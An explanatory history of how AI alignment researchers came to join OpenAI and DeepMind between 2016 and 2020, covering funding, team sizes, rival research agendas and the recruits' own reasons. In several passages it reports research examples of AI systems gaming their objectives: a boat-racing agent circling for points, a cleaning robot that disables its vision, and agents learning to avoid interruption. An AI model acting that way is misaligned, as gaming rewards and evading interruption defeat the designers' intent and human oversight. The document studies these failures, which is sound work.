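# Why alignment researchers joined OpenAI and DeepMind from 2016 to 2020, and what they founded afterwards

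## Who was working on AI alignment in 2016, and where?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI systems. Between 2016 and 2020, many of the best-known alignment researchers joined OpenAI and DeepMind, which were building some of the most capable AI systems of the time. Few people founded independent nonprofits for technical alignment research in those years. From about 2021, several researchers who had joined the labs left and started their own organisations.

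A frontier lab is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Its safety team is the group whose main job is technical safety research. An independent organisation does alignment research but is not part of a frontier lab or university.

The word "alignment" was still fairly new in 2016, and people disagree about where it came from. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one participant reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, denied coining it. Rob Bensinger, replying in the thread, recalls Russell suggesting the term in 2014. Paul Christiano, who became one of the best-known people in the field, still preferred "AI control" in 2016, according to another LessWrong post, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. Much of what is now called alignment research therefore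 had other names at the time.

### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had worked on alignment the longest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it under a different name in 2000, and according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* they meant to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI. The aim later shifted to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. MIRI's research team grew from three people to six during 2015. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports donations of $2,285,200 for 2016, 44% more than the year before, and seven research fellows and assistant fellows in March 2017. MIRI hoped to have ten within a few months.

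The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded in 2005, was part of the University of Oxford. Its director, Nick Bostrom, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience. FHI mostly studied large strategic questions about humanity's future and did only a little technical work. Its *FHI Annual Review 2016* describes one technical paper, which FHI's Stuart Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. The paper was about reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. If people keep interrupting such an agent, it may learn to change its behavior in response, for instance by avoiding the interruptions. Armstrong and Orseau looked for a way to interrupt certain agents repeatedly without the agents learning anything from it. Researchers at the labs and the older institutes were therefore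 already working together before most of the moves took place.

At Berkeley, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016 with a large grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. He and MIRI had earlier won $75,000 for a joint project on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that let people correct them. They cancelled the project because they could not fill its one postdoctoral post in time.

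DeepMind was a London company that Google owned. Google had a separate deep learning group, Google Brain, where a few people had become interested in safety.

OpenAI was the newcomer. Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose goal was to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. They and other donors, including Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. OpenAI still described itself as a nonprofit research company on an undated early version of its website, when it had 60 full-time researchers and engineers.

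Researchers who left MIRI or a university for OpenAI in 2016 were joining a nonprofit, while those who went to DeepMind were joining a commercial firm. But OpenAI was not an alignment organisation. Its launch announcement warned that human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", yet it mentioned no safety team, and the founding staff it listed were research engineers and scientists whose work was building AI.

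### Money and head counts

The best contemporary estimate of the field's size comes from Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), published that February on a website of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. He counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe from superintelligent machines. He estimated that they spent $1.75m in 2014, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI, then $3.28m in 2015 and $6.56m in 2016. MIRI's budget in 2016 was as large as the whole field's in 2014. More than 50 organisations had an explicit AI safety programme by 2016, but those other than MIRI spent less than $100,000 each on average.

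For the end of 2016 Farquhar gives these numbers of technical researchers:

- MIRI had 7 research fellows, the largest group anywhere.
- DeepMind probably had between 3 and 4 full-time equivalents (FTE), a measure that adds part-time work up into whole jobs.
- OpenAI and Google Brain probably had 0.5 to 1.5 FTE. His wording leaves it unclear whether he means each of them or the two together.

Even on the more generous reading, the three lab groups had at most 7 FTE in total, about as many as MIRI. The list leaves out university researchers, many of whom had small grants from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

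The lab figures are soft. Farquhar based the DeepMind number on hiring anecdotes and had no confirmation from the company, and most of the people in it had arrived only at the very end of the year. His spending totals need more care still. He assumed that each industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, with overheads and computing included, so a thinly funded nonprofit researcher who moved to OpenAI would become roughly ten times as expensive in his figures without doing any more work. Several people had just made such moves from MIRI and FHI, and he warned that the effect on output might be smaller than the effect on spending. (He also allowed that a researcher might conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind.)

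Lab salaries inflated the total, but they can explain only part of the $3.28m rise in spending in 2016. Seven FTE at $300,000 would have cost $2.1m over a full year, and most of the DeepMind group was there for only a small part of 2016. Real growth elsewhere must account for a good part of the rise, and Farquhar points to the Future of Life Institute's grants. He had to guess when that money was spent, too, since universities often spend a grant long after they win it.

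Farquhar wrote that MIRI "remains the only non-profit doing technical research". This is not literally true, because OpenAI was also a nonprofit, and he counts its safety researchers in the next sentence. He seems to have grouped OpenAI with industry. But among the groups described here, MIRI was the only independent organisation, since FHI and CHAI were part of universities and the rest were part of labs. On his account, someone who wanted a full-time job in technical alignment research at an independent organisation could apply only to MIRI.

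### Two ways of doing the research

MIRI had a distinctive idea of the work, and its main research plan was mathematical. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained the reasoning in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They argued that testing cannot establish this, because a very capable system may find strategies that its designers never imagined and that no test environment brings out. Their example was a real experiment in which a search algorithm was set to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

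Confidence in an advanced system would therefore require an exact statement of the problem it is meant to solve and an account of why this particular system will solve it. The account has to wait until someone builds such systems, but people could start on the problem statement at once because that work is theoretical.

Soares and Fallenstein compared the situation to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, in which a machine searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but it is hard to explain why any practical program should play well without the idea of the tree. MIRI wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields the application had come before the theory, but argued that this order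 is too dangerous where mistakes can cost lives.

One of the topics MIRI researchers studied was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner who lacks facts about the world but sees every logical consequence of what it already knows. Real reasoners have limited time, so they must also guess at mathematical statements they have not yet proved or refuted. MIRI's main result of 2016, Scott Garrabrant's "logical induction", is a procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to such statements before they are proved. It is modeled on a stock market whose prices no trader can reliably exploit. None of this work involved training a machine learning system.

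The other style was empirical, which in this context means training and testing real machine learning systems. Its founding document appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that arises from poor design. They described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

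- *Avoiding negative side effects.* The robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, even if nobody told it about vases.
- *Avoiding reward hacking.* A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, though it cannot ask a person about every object.
- *Safe exploration.* It may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
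- *Robustness to distributional shift.* What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who was by then at OpenAI, described a real case of reward hacking in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could steer in a circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. The makeshift radio experiment, which Amodei and colleagues also cite, showed the same kind of failure. The two camps largely shared the worry but disagreed about what to do about it first.

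In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues broke safety problems into pieces that a machine learning researcher could work on. One problem was how to keep a robot from causing unwanted side effects. Penalising it for any change from the starting state, using some distance measure d(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>0</sub>), would make it resist every change, including those that other people make. A better penalty compares the present state with how the world would have looked had the robot stayed passive. But "passive" is hard to define, since suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box would not count as passive. The paper left the problem unsolved, but it proposed experiments for each of its five problems. One was to train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and test whether its confidence still matched its accuracy on noisy or accented speech.

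They were also recruiting. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), acknowledged that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible yet. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) fairly described how the mathematical agenda differed from that of *Concrete Problems*. The mathematical agenda began with the long-term problems that people understood least, on the grounds that those would need the most work and might change how researchers saw the whole problem. *Concrete Problems* began with the long-term problems that applied best to existing systems, because those were the easiest to connect to what AI researchers already did. The first approach risks producing theory that has no bearing on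 the systems engineers build, and the second risks producing experimental results on weak systems that don't carry over to much stronger ones. Nobody in 2016 had evidence that could settle which approach was better.

In May 2016, half of MIRI's research team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) turned to a second agenda closer to machine learning (MIRI, 2016). It overlapped with *Concrete Problems* on side effects and oversight, but focused more on the long term and less on present-day systems. In its review of the year, MIRI rated its progress on logical uncertainty "sizable", but reported "limited" and "weak-to-modest" progress in the two areas that the new agenda emphasised. It attributed the weaker progress partly to how preliminary the work was and partly to the time its researchers had spent writing up papers.

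The empirical programme had no independent organisation. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, three at Google Brain and one each at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. In early 2017, Farquhar still considered MIRI's agenda the field's largest coherent research project. He wrote that, for the sake of variety, someone needed to develop research leaders within the AI community who could take *Concrete Problems* forward.

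## Who joined the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and when?

Dario Amodei, a lead author of *Concrete Problems*, left Google for OpenAI in July 2016, a month after the paper appeared. By the end of 2020, at least twelve other people known for their work on alignment or AI policy had joined OpenAI or DeepMind. The table lists them, along with Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders. "About" marks an approximate date that no dated first-hand account confirms. "By" marks the earliest date the person was certainly there.

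| Person | Previous post | Lab | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google | OpenAI | July 2016 | December 2020 |
| Paul Christiano | Doctorate at Berkeley | OpenAI | 2017, by July | January 2021 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain | OpenAI | about 2017 | about 2019, for DeepMind |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | OpenAI | about 2018 | about the end of 2020 |
| Daniel Ziegler | Doctorate at Stanford, barely begun | OpenAI | mid-2018 | about 2021 |
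| Beth Barnes | Uncertain | OpenAI | about 2019 | about 2022 |
| Miles Brundage | FHI | OpenAI (policy) | by February 2019 | 2024 |
| Amanda Askell | Doctorate in philosophy | OpenAI (policy) | by February 2019 | about the end of 2020 |
| Shane Legg | None (co-founder) | DeepMind | 2010 | still there |
| Jan Leike | FHI, for about six months | DeepMind | around the end of 2016 | early 2021, for OpenAI |
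| Victoria Krakovna | Doctorate in statistics and machine learning | DeepMind | about the end of 2016 | still there |
| Tom Everitt | Doctorate at the Australian National University | DeepMind | about 2018 | no known departure |
| Richard Ngo | Student at Cambridge | DeepMind | about 2018 | about 2020 |
| Rohin Shah | Doctorate at Berkeley | DeepMind | about 2020 | still there |

### OpenAI's recruits

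Amodei gave the date himself in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on doing good through one's career. He had a doctorate in physics, had worked at Baidu and Google, and had helped lead the speech-recognition project Deep Speech 2. He joined OpenAI when it was only a few months old. A year later he described its safety team as himself and Paul Christiano, so Christiano must have joined by July 2017. In June 2016 Christiano was still at Berkeley, and he was the university's author on *Concrete Problems*.

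Daniel Ziegler recalls in Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018) that he went on leave from his doctorate at Stanford after two weeks, helped a little with a project at CHAI, and then spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's job interview. OpenAI and MIRI both offered him a job. He had been at OpenAI for about four months when he gave the published interview, which came out on 2 November 2018. In it he mentions OpenAI's robotic hand, released that July, as recent, so he must have started at OpenAI some time between April and early July.

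Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell worked on policy at OpenAI with Jack Clark, its policy director, and were not members of the safety team. Both had joined by February 2019, when 80,000 Hours interviewed the three of them on the day OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 (*Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*).

The dates for Irving, Olah and Barnes are less certain. Olah was still at Google in June 2016, when he wrote its announcement of *Concrete Problems*. AI Watch, Issa Rice's database of people in the field, lists him at Google Brain and OpenAI, without years. The database is useful for checking who worked where, but it is patchy. It lists Barnes under two versions of her first name, and neither entry includes OpenAI.

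### DeepMind's recruits

Legg took part in the safety work himself, co-writing a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with five other researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI. He is now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and leads its AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council works to protect the company's systems and research against extreme risks from powerful AGI.

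All three of DeepMind's founders interviewed Jan Leike for his job there. In Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), he says this was unusual and happened because the safety team was very small and DeepMind was just building it up. Before joining, he earned his doctorate at the Australian National University and then spent about six months as a postdoctoral researcher at FHI.

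Leike does not give his starting date there, but he probably joined DeepMind around the end of 2016. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, introduces him as having worked at DeepMind for four years before he joined OpenAI in early 2021. Speaking in 2017, Leike says that most of the previous year's work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, happened before he came. This date also fits Farquhar's account of when most of DeepMind's safety researchers arrived.

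Victoria Krakovna probably belonged to the same intake. In Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she says that during her doctorate, on the border of statistics and machine learning, she became convinced that AI safety mattered and helped to found the institute. She has stayed at DeepMind since joining. Her profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, titled *Victoria Krakovna*, lists her on DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team. Tom Everitt came from the same Australian university as Leike.

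Richard Ngo's dates are the least certain. Longterm Wiki's *Richard Ngo at Google DeepMind (AI Safety Researcher)*, a machine-made record, lists him at DeepMind from 2020 to 2022, but the automated check published with it confirmed only that he was a research engineer on the AGI safety team. He was more probably there from about 2018 to about 2020, since he afterwards returned to Cambridge and then worked at OpenAI. AI Watch lists him at Cambridge and OpenAI but omits DeepMind.

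Rohin Shah joined last, after a doctorate at Berkeley. He had been in the field since 2017, according to a 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours. He now runs DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, which was advertising several posts in July 2026 (Farquhar and Shah, 2026, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*).

### Where they came from

Excluding Legg, thirteen people in the table took a job at one of the two labs. Where they had been before matters a good deal, because nonprofits lose a researcher when someone leaves one for a lab, but not when someone moves from Google to OpenAI.

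Only Leike and Brundage clearly left a post at a nonprofit or an academic institute. Both are weak examples of the independent sector losing staff, because they came from FHI, which was a university institute. Brundage also worked on policy, and Leike had been at FHI for half a year and remained a research associate there after he moved to DeepMind. Barnes may be a third case, but AI Watch suggests that she came from CHAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which were university institutes too. Nobody in the table is known to have left a technical research job at MIRI.

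The table lists well-known names and probably misses people. According to Farquhar, several researchers had moved from MIRI and FHI to the labs by early 2017, but the table includes only one of them, Leike. The others may include Girish Sastry and Ryan Carey, whom AI Watch lists at both FHI and OpenAI, and Benjamin Mann and Jeremy Schlatter, whom it lists at both MIRI and OpenAI. The entries have no dates, so some of these people may have moved in the opposite direction. Farquhar may also have been counting people with looser ties, such as Christiano. He was a doctoral student when OpenAI hired him, but AI Watch connects him with ten organisations over his career, including MIRI and FHI.

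Seven of the thirteen had just finished a degree or were still students: Christiano, Ziegler, Askell, Krakovna, Everitt, Ngo and Shah. No nonprofit lost a member of its research staff when they joined a lab. Krakovna had co-founded a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, but it mostly ran events and gave grants, and she kept her title as co-founder. The nonprofits did lose the chance to hire these seven people. MIRI, which was small enough for one engineer to matter, had already made Ziegler an offer.

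Amodei, Olah and Irving all came from Google, so their moves took nobody away from the nonprofits. Alignment research may even have gained from the moves, since Amodei told Wiblin that he worked mainly on safety at OpenAI. Other recruits from industry and academia had no background in alignment. By 2020, one of OpenAI's safety teams consisted mostly of former physicists.

Most of the researchers whose careers are easiest to trace did not leave nonprofits to join the labs. If the labs held back the independent organisations, they did so mainly by hiring young researchers who might otherwise have joined or started one.

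### How small the teams were

In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff. Two of them were on the safety team, and a third safety researcher, whom Amodei did not name, was to start within weeks. Amodei was one of the two, but he also worked on strategy, such as how AI organisations might cooperate, and on transfer learning, which means getting a system to use what it learned on one task in another. He described the transfer learning project as only "a little bit safety motivated".

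OpenAI was growing slowly by choice. Amodei said it was trying to stay smaller than DeepMind and hire only the people it wanted most.

In late summer or autumn 2018, Ziegler said the safety team had "like six people", with a couple more about to join. So it had tripled in little more than a year, but was still slightly smaller than MIRI's research staff had been in early 2017. He told Wiblin and Harris that the team had just opened a job for a software engineer with no machine learning experience. It now had enough routine work for one, such as building a website to collect people's judgements and making experiments run faster.

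By May 2020 OpenAI had several safety teams. Danny Hernandez, who worked on one of them, described four in 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*:

- Reflection, which Christiano led, studied how to make systems take human feedback well and do what people really want.
- Clarity worked on interpretability, which means finding out what goes on inside a neural network. It had recently published pictures of what the individual neurons in several well-known models respond to.
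- Foresight, Hernandez's own team, studied trends in machine learning and tried to predict where the field was going.
- A fourth team worked on safe exploration, one of the five topics of *Concrete Problems*.

Hernandez gave no total but said that Foresight had three physicists. If each of the four teams had three to five people, there were 12 to 20 in all, but this is only a guess.

Any such total also depends on what counts as safety work. The Foresight team had just published a paper showing that language models improve smoothly and predictably as they get bigger. Hernandez classed the team with safety because he thought decisions about AI go better when people know what is coming. But he said that better prediction makes an organisation more capable as well as safer, and a company that wanted to build larger models could use the same result. A stricter definition of safety would exclude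 much of Foresight from the total.

DeepMind's numbers are vaguer. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in March 2018, Leike said "we don't have that many people yet." Wiblin mentions in it that his July 2017 interview with Amodei was a few months old, so Leike was describing the second half of 2017. Leike said the team wanted to hire more people with doctorates in machine learning but could not find enough who also wanted to work on safety.

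At the end of 2019, Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) introduced Leike as head of the agent alignment team, one of three teams in DeepMind's technical AGI group. No head count from that time has been found, but later figures suggest an upper limit. In 2024 the comparable teams had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is counted, after growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the following months. These figures imply 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, and the group was no larger than that in 2020 unless it shrank in between.

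On these rough figures, the two labs together had a few dozen safety researchers at most in 2020. DeepMind's safety researchers were also a very small part of its staff. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* gives an undated figure of around 700 for the whole company. A safety group of seven, about twice Farquhar's estimate for 2016, would have been 1% of that.

### Moves between labs, and out of them

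The two labs' safety teams knew each other well and worked on similar problems. OpenAI's entire safety team helped write their joint paper in 2017, and Leike said at the time that they were already working on a sequel and that he wanted the two labs to collaborate more. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in about 2019. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021, just after several of OpenAI's safety researchers had left.

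Some of these people were only loosely attached to a safety team, or even to a lab. Catherine Olsson, for example, spent three years on a neuroscience doctorate at New York University and then joined OpenAI as a software engineer. By late 2018 she was at Google Brain, in a group that studied adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels them. She considered this work a contribution to safety. She also told Wiblin and Harris that "AI safety" was not really one field, because proving theorems about decision-making at MIRI had almost nothing in common with training systems on human feedback at OpenAI.

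Moves from a lab to an independent organisation were rarer in these years. The best-known is Evan Hubinger's move to MIRI, where he took a research job after interning at OpenAI in about 2019. As an intern, he did not have to give up a permanent lab job to go there.

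## What reasons did the researchers give for joining a lab?

Four of the thirteen recruits, Amodei, Leike, Christiano and Ziegler, have explained in interviews why they chose a lab, and so has Olsson, who joined OpenAI as a software engineer. Some of these accounts are better evidence than others, because Amodei, Leike and Ziegler spoke within about a year of starting, while Christiano's fullest explanation dates from 2023, two years after he left OpenAI. But Amodei and Leike both wanted to hire people, and 80,000 Hours was interviewing them for listeners who wanted jobs like theirs, so neither had much reason to dwell on the drawbacks.

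### Safety research needs experiments

Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he went to FHI to concentrate on theory, which had been the focus of his doctorate. He had since come to think "that empirical research is more valuable in this space", and this made DeepMind the better place for him. He said that few people had tried empirical work on safety, that there was plenty of it to do, and that he found it easier to approach. He still thought that other people should work on theory.

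Leike said in his December 2019 Future of Life Institute interview that nobody knew what AGI would look like when he began his doctorate, so he wanted a subject that would not go out of date. He chose AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts the future from a weighted average of all the computer programs that could be producing what it observes, then chooses the sequence of actions that it expects to earn the most reward. Nobody can build it, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, but people can prove theorems about it. Leike worked with MIRI on one of its flaws. AIXI is designed for environments that a computer could simulate, but no computer could simulate AIXI, so the model fails in a world that contains another agent like itself. He and his co-authors devised a variant that can learn to predict such agents.

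Two DeepMind systems then convinced him that deep reinforcement learning, the kind that uses large neural networks, was promising. They were DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, and AlphaGo.

Leike's mathematical tools were little use on systems like these. For example, he would have liked a formula for how much training data a network of a given size needs. Researchers can prove such results for small problems, where the agent keeps a separate record for every situation it might meet, but they mostly can't once the agent has to generalise from one situation to another. Even a simple method of generalising fails completely on some problems with only two possible states, and neural networks are far more complicated. Leike could try to develop the missing theory, as many able people had been trying to do for years, or run experiments on existing agents.

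Leike probably changed his mind more slowly than the 2019 account suggests. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. If Leike's six months at FHI ended around the end of that year, he went there to do theory after the match. Part of the change may even have come after he arrived at DeepMind.

Amodei's preference for experiments came from his engineering work on speech recognition. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could be perfect for an American speaker and terrible for a British or Indian one. Such failures interested him because they were silent and hard to predict. The AI safety community discussed utility functions and incentives in terms he found too abstract to act on. He told Wiblin that he was "pretty suspicious" of any work without an empirical feedback loop, because people fool themselves so easily, but he said some of the mathematical work might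 prove productive.

At about the same time, Amodei spoke to the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who published his notes on his website, jefftk, as *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei told him that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, even for someone with no interest in the long term, because this keeps the research grounded. Kaufman asked why anyone should do this work for altruistic reasons if companies already want systems that do what they intend. Amodei answered that safety research is more valuable in the long run than in the short run, so companies will do too little of it. He added that there were more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, so which ones were explored depended heavily on what individual researchers cared about.

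Leike and Amodei both knew that all of this depended on present-day systems resembling future ones closely enough to teach us about them. Leike said that experiments make sense if you think existing systems can teach you something useful about later ones. Amodei conceded that short-term work might not generalise. His compromise was to look for problems that take the same form in weak and powerful systems and study them in the weak ones. If the work proved irrelevant to safety, he said, he would just have done some ordinary machine learning, and people would work on safety later.

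MIRI disagreed with them on this point. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that testing cannot establish that a very capable system is safe. If that is right, experiments give fast feedback on the wrong question. Amodei's fallback also looks much weaker, because it works only if the hard part of the problem can be left until later.

The disagreement about method was partly a disagreement about how hard alignment is. Amodei described people at places like MIRI as believing that catastrophe was the default outcome, or that avoiding it meant solving "some incredibly hard math problem". He rejected both claims, and guessed that there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. Christiano also disagreed with MIRI's researchers. When Bergal (2019) asked why he was relatively hopeful about advanced AI, he said he did not think there was good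 evidence for confident pessimism. People can learn what they need from each generation of systems if alignment is a moderately hard engineering problem, but they may not get enough attempts if it is as hard as MIRI feared.

The strongest evidence against Leike and Amodei's view would be a safety method that worked in repeated experiments and then failed without warning on a more capable system. Evidence against MIRI's view would be a series of experiments that exposed important failures early enough for people to fix them. Neither would show that the experiments had to happen at a lab, since a researcher could accept everything Leike and Amodei said about feedback and still train neural networks at a university or nonprofit with enough engineers and computers.

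### A place on the project that builds AGI

The argument from position favours the labs directly. Amodei reported it as OpenAI's institutional view that people have to be at the forefront of AI to work on safety, and that people at the forefront are better able to build safety into the final system. He did not present either claim as his own reason for joining. He said he had come because OpenAI had a number of very talented researchers and was a good environment for thinking about safety alongside AI research already under way.

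The first claim is about learning and the second is about influence, so they need different evidence. Christiano separated them in 2018, when an interviewer asked him how important it was for the best safety team to be at the organisation with the best machine learning. He said it was not very important for working out how to align AI, since researchers needed machine learning expertise around them but could find enough of it at a place that did reasonably good work. He thought it was quite important for getting that knowledge used. The only practical way he could see to do that was for people who had made a career of alignment to help build the powerful system.

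So Christiano, an OpenAI researcher, rejected half of the view that Amodei attributed to OpenAI. If he was right, a good university group or a well-equipped nonprofit could have done the research, and the case for joining a lab depended on influence.

He did not think researchers had to pick the winning lab years in advance. They could work at one of the organisations that might build dangerous AI, then gather wherever it was being built once that became clear. He hoped the labs would be actively looking for safety researchers by then. This hope relied on another of his disagreements with MIRI's researchers. He told Bergal that people who were not yet worried about AI might become worried as it approached human level.

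Leike gave the strongest version of the argument in the 2019 interview. He said that anyone working on alignment should want to be part of the project that builds AGI: "Be there and have impact while that happens." He also had a technical reason. He expected alignment to come from the overall procedure for training a system and combining its parts, rather than from a change to one algorithm that a lab might copy from someone else's paper. People would need to know the technology in detail to design that procedure. He therefore thought that nobody could add safety at the end, and that theoretical work alone could not achieve alignment by informing a few design decisions. He had been at DeepMind for about three years by then, so the interview is better evidence of why he stayed than of why he joined.

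The argument from influence holds only if the researchers' lab becomes important and its leaders listen to them when safety conflicts with the lab's other goals. A lab that overruled its safety team on an important decision would be evidence against the argument. So would a lab that readily adopted safety methods from outsiders, because researchers would then not need to join. The departures from OpenAI at the end of 2020 are relevant to how much influence the safety researchers had.

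Joining also had a possible drawback, because talented people may help a lab build powerful AI sooner. Amodei said he was not trying to slow AI down and that "maybe it accelerates progress a little bit", though he thought the effect was probably minor. Leike thought people worried too much about working on AI capabilities early in their careers and should concentrate on building their skills. Neither offered evidence about the size of the effect. The effect matters more on MIRI's view than on theirs, because faster progress leaves less time for theory.

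In 2017, a safety researcher's influence inside a lab was mostly the chance to persuade colleagues. Amodei said that most people at OpenAI thought the safety issues were at least worth thinking about, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete work on them yet. He had been trying to change their minds with *Concrete Problems* and the paper on human preferences. Some were convinced, but others replied that this was just machine learning and that they could not see what it had to do with AGI.

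Christiano later gained more formal influence at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (September 2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, five years after he had left. In between, he had founded his own nonprofit and advised the US government. The foundation praised him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. His case shows that a researcher can leave a lab and later gain a say in how it handles safety. It is weaker evidence that someone who had never worked there could do the same, because he had spent four years at OpenAI and led its alignment research.

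### Skills and colleagues

Leike's comment about independent researchers was advice about training more than an argument for joining a lab. Wiblin had asked him how far people should follow the usual machine learning path and work somewhere like DeepMind, and how far they should do safety research alone or in like-minded groups outside such institutions. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that people who try early on to be independent researchers "tend not to be very successful with that". He recommended one of the more established ways of learning to do research, mainly a doctorate, which he valued as a package of useful skills. He thought many people rushed into safety work before they had those skills.

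Leike was advising beginners, so his advice does not imply that trained researchers would have failed if they had set up a nonprofit. He, Amodei and Christiano all had doctorates. Leike also gave no examples, and few people can have tried working independently by 2017. Some of them may have worked alone because no lab or university would take them, in which case their results would be weak evidence about the effect of working independently. MIRI, which was neither a lab nor a university, had produced logical induction, but that was mathematics, which does not need a team of engineers.

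Researchers who were already trained were drawn by the colleagues they would have. DeepMind employed research engineers to build and tune models, which left researchers like Leike more time for ideas. Two famous professors sat across from his desk, and he could just start talking to them. Amodei cited the talent at OpenAI and was determined to keep hiring standards high. OpenAI did not lower its machine learning standard for people who wanted to work on safety. He said that plenty of people in the AI community cared about safety, but very strong machine learning researchers were scarce. A nonprofit that wanted to do the same kind of work would have had to compete with the labs for those researchers.

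Ziegler needed colleagues for a different reason. He had left Stanford partly because he had no vision of his own for safety research that would make a real difference. He compared the various groups' work, decided that OpenAI's safety team had the most promising approach, and joined a team with an "existing research agenda that I could just help out with", as he told Wiblin and Harris. He could have worked as an engineer without joining a lab, since he also had the offer from MIRI, which was hiring software engineers at the time, according to Olsson. His choice is therefore fairly good evidence that he preferred OpenAI's research, but little evidence of how he viewed founding an organisation, which usually takes the kind of plan he said he lacked.

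Olsson described more ordinary motives. She had found her neuroscience doctorate solitary and slow, and she wanted to work in a team that got results faster. Machine learning was on the rise, and she mentions "career prestige and high pay" among her reasons for moving into it. She had friends who worried about the long-term effects of AI, and she liked the idea of an employer that thought about the benefit of humanity. She wrote to Greg Brockman, whom she knew slightly from university, to ask whether he had any jobs. Her interest in long-term risks grew only after she arrived and realised how few people were thinking seriously about them. Other recruits may have had similar motives but not mentioned them in an interview about doing good.

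Wanting to work with the best colleagues is a somewhat circular reason for joining a lab. Once a few strong researchers had joined OpenAI and DeepMind, the next one had a good reason to follow them. The same reasoning would apply to an independent organisation if enough good people moved there together, so it doesn't show that a lab was the best place for the field as a whole.

### Getting empirical work started

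Leike had moved to the kind of research he considered more valuable and found easier, whereas Christiano took on work that suited him less well because he thought somebody had to do it. Christiano told TIME in 2023 that his doctorate was in learning theory and that theoretical research was definitely his comparative advantage. He nevertheless spent four years on empirical work at OpenAI, in significant part because so little empirical alignment research existed. He thought he could help it get started there and do "some very basic stuff that really should happen".

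His claim about the shortage of people is believable, because the safety teams at both labs were tiny when he joined. One more capable researcher makes a large difference in a group that small.

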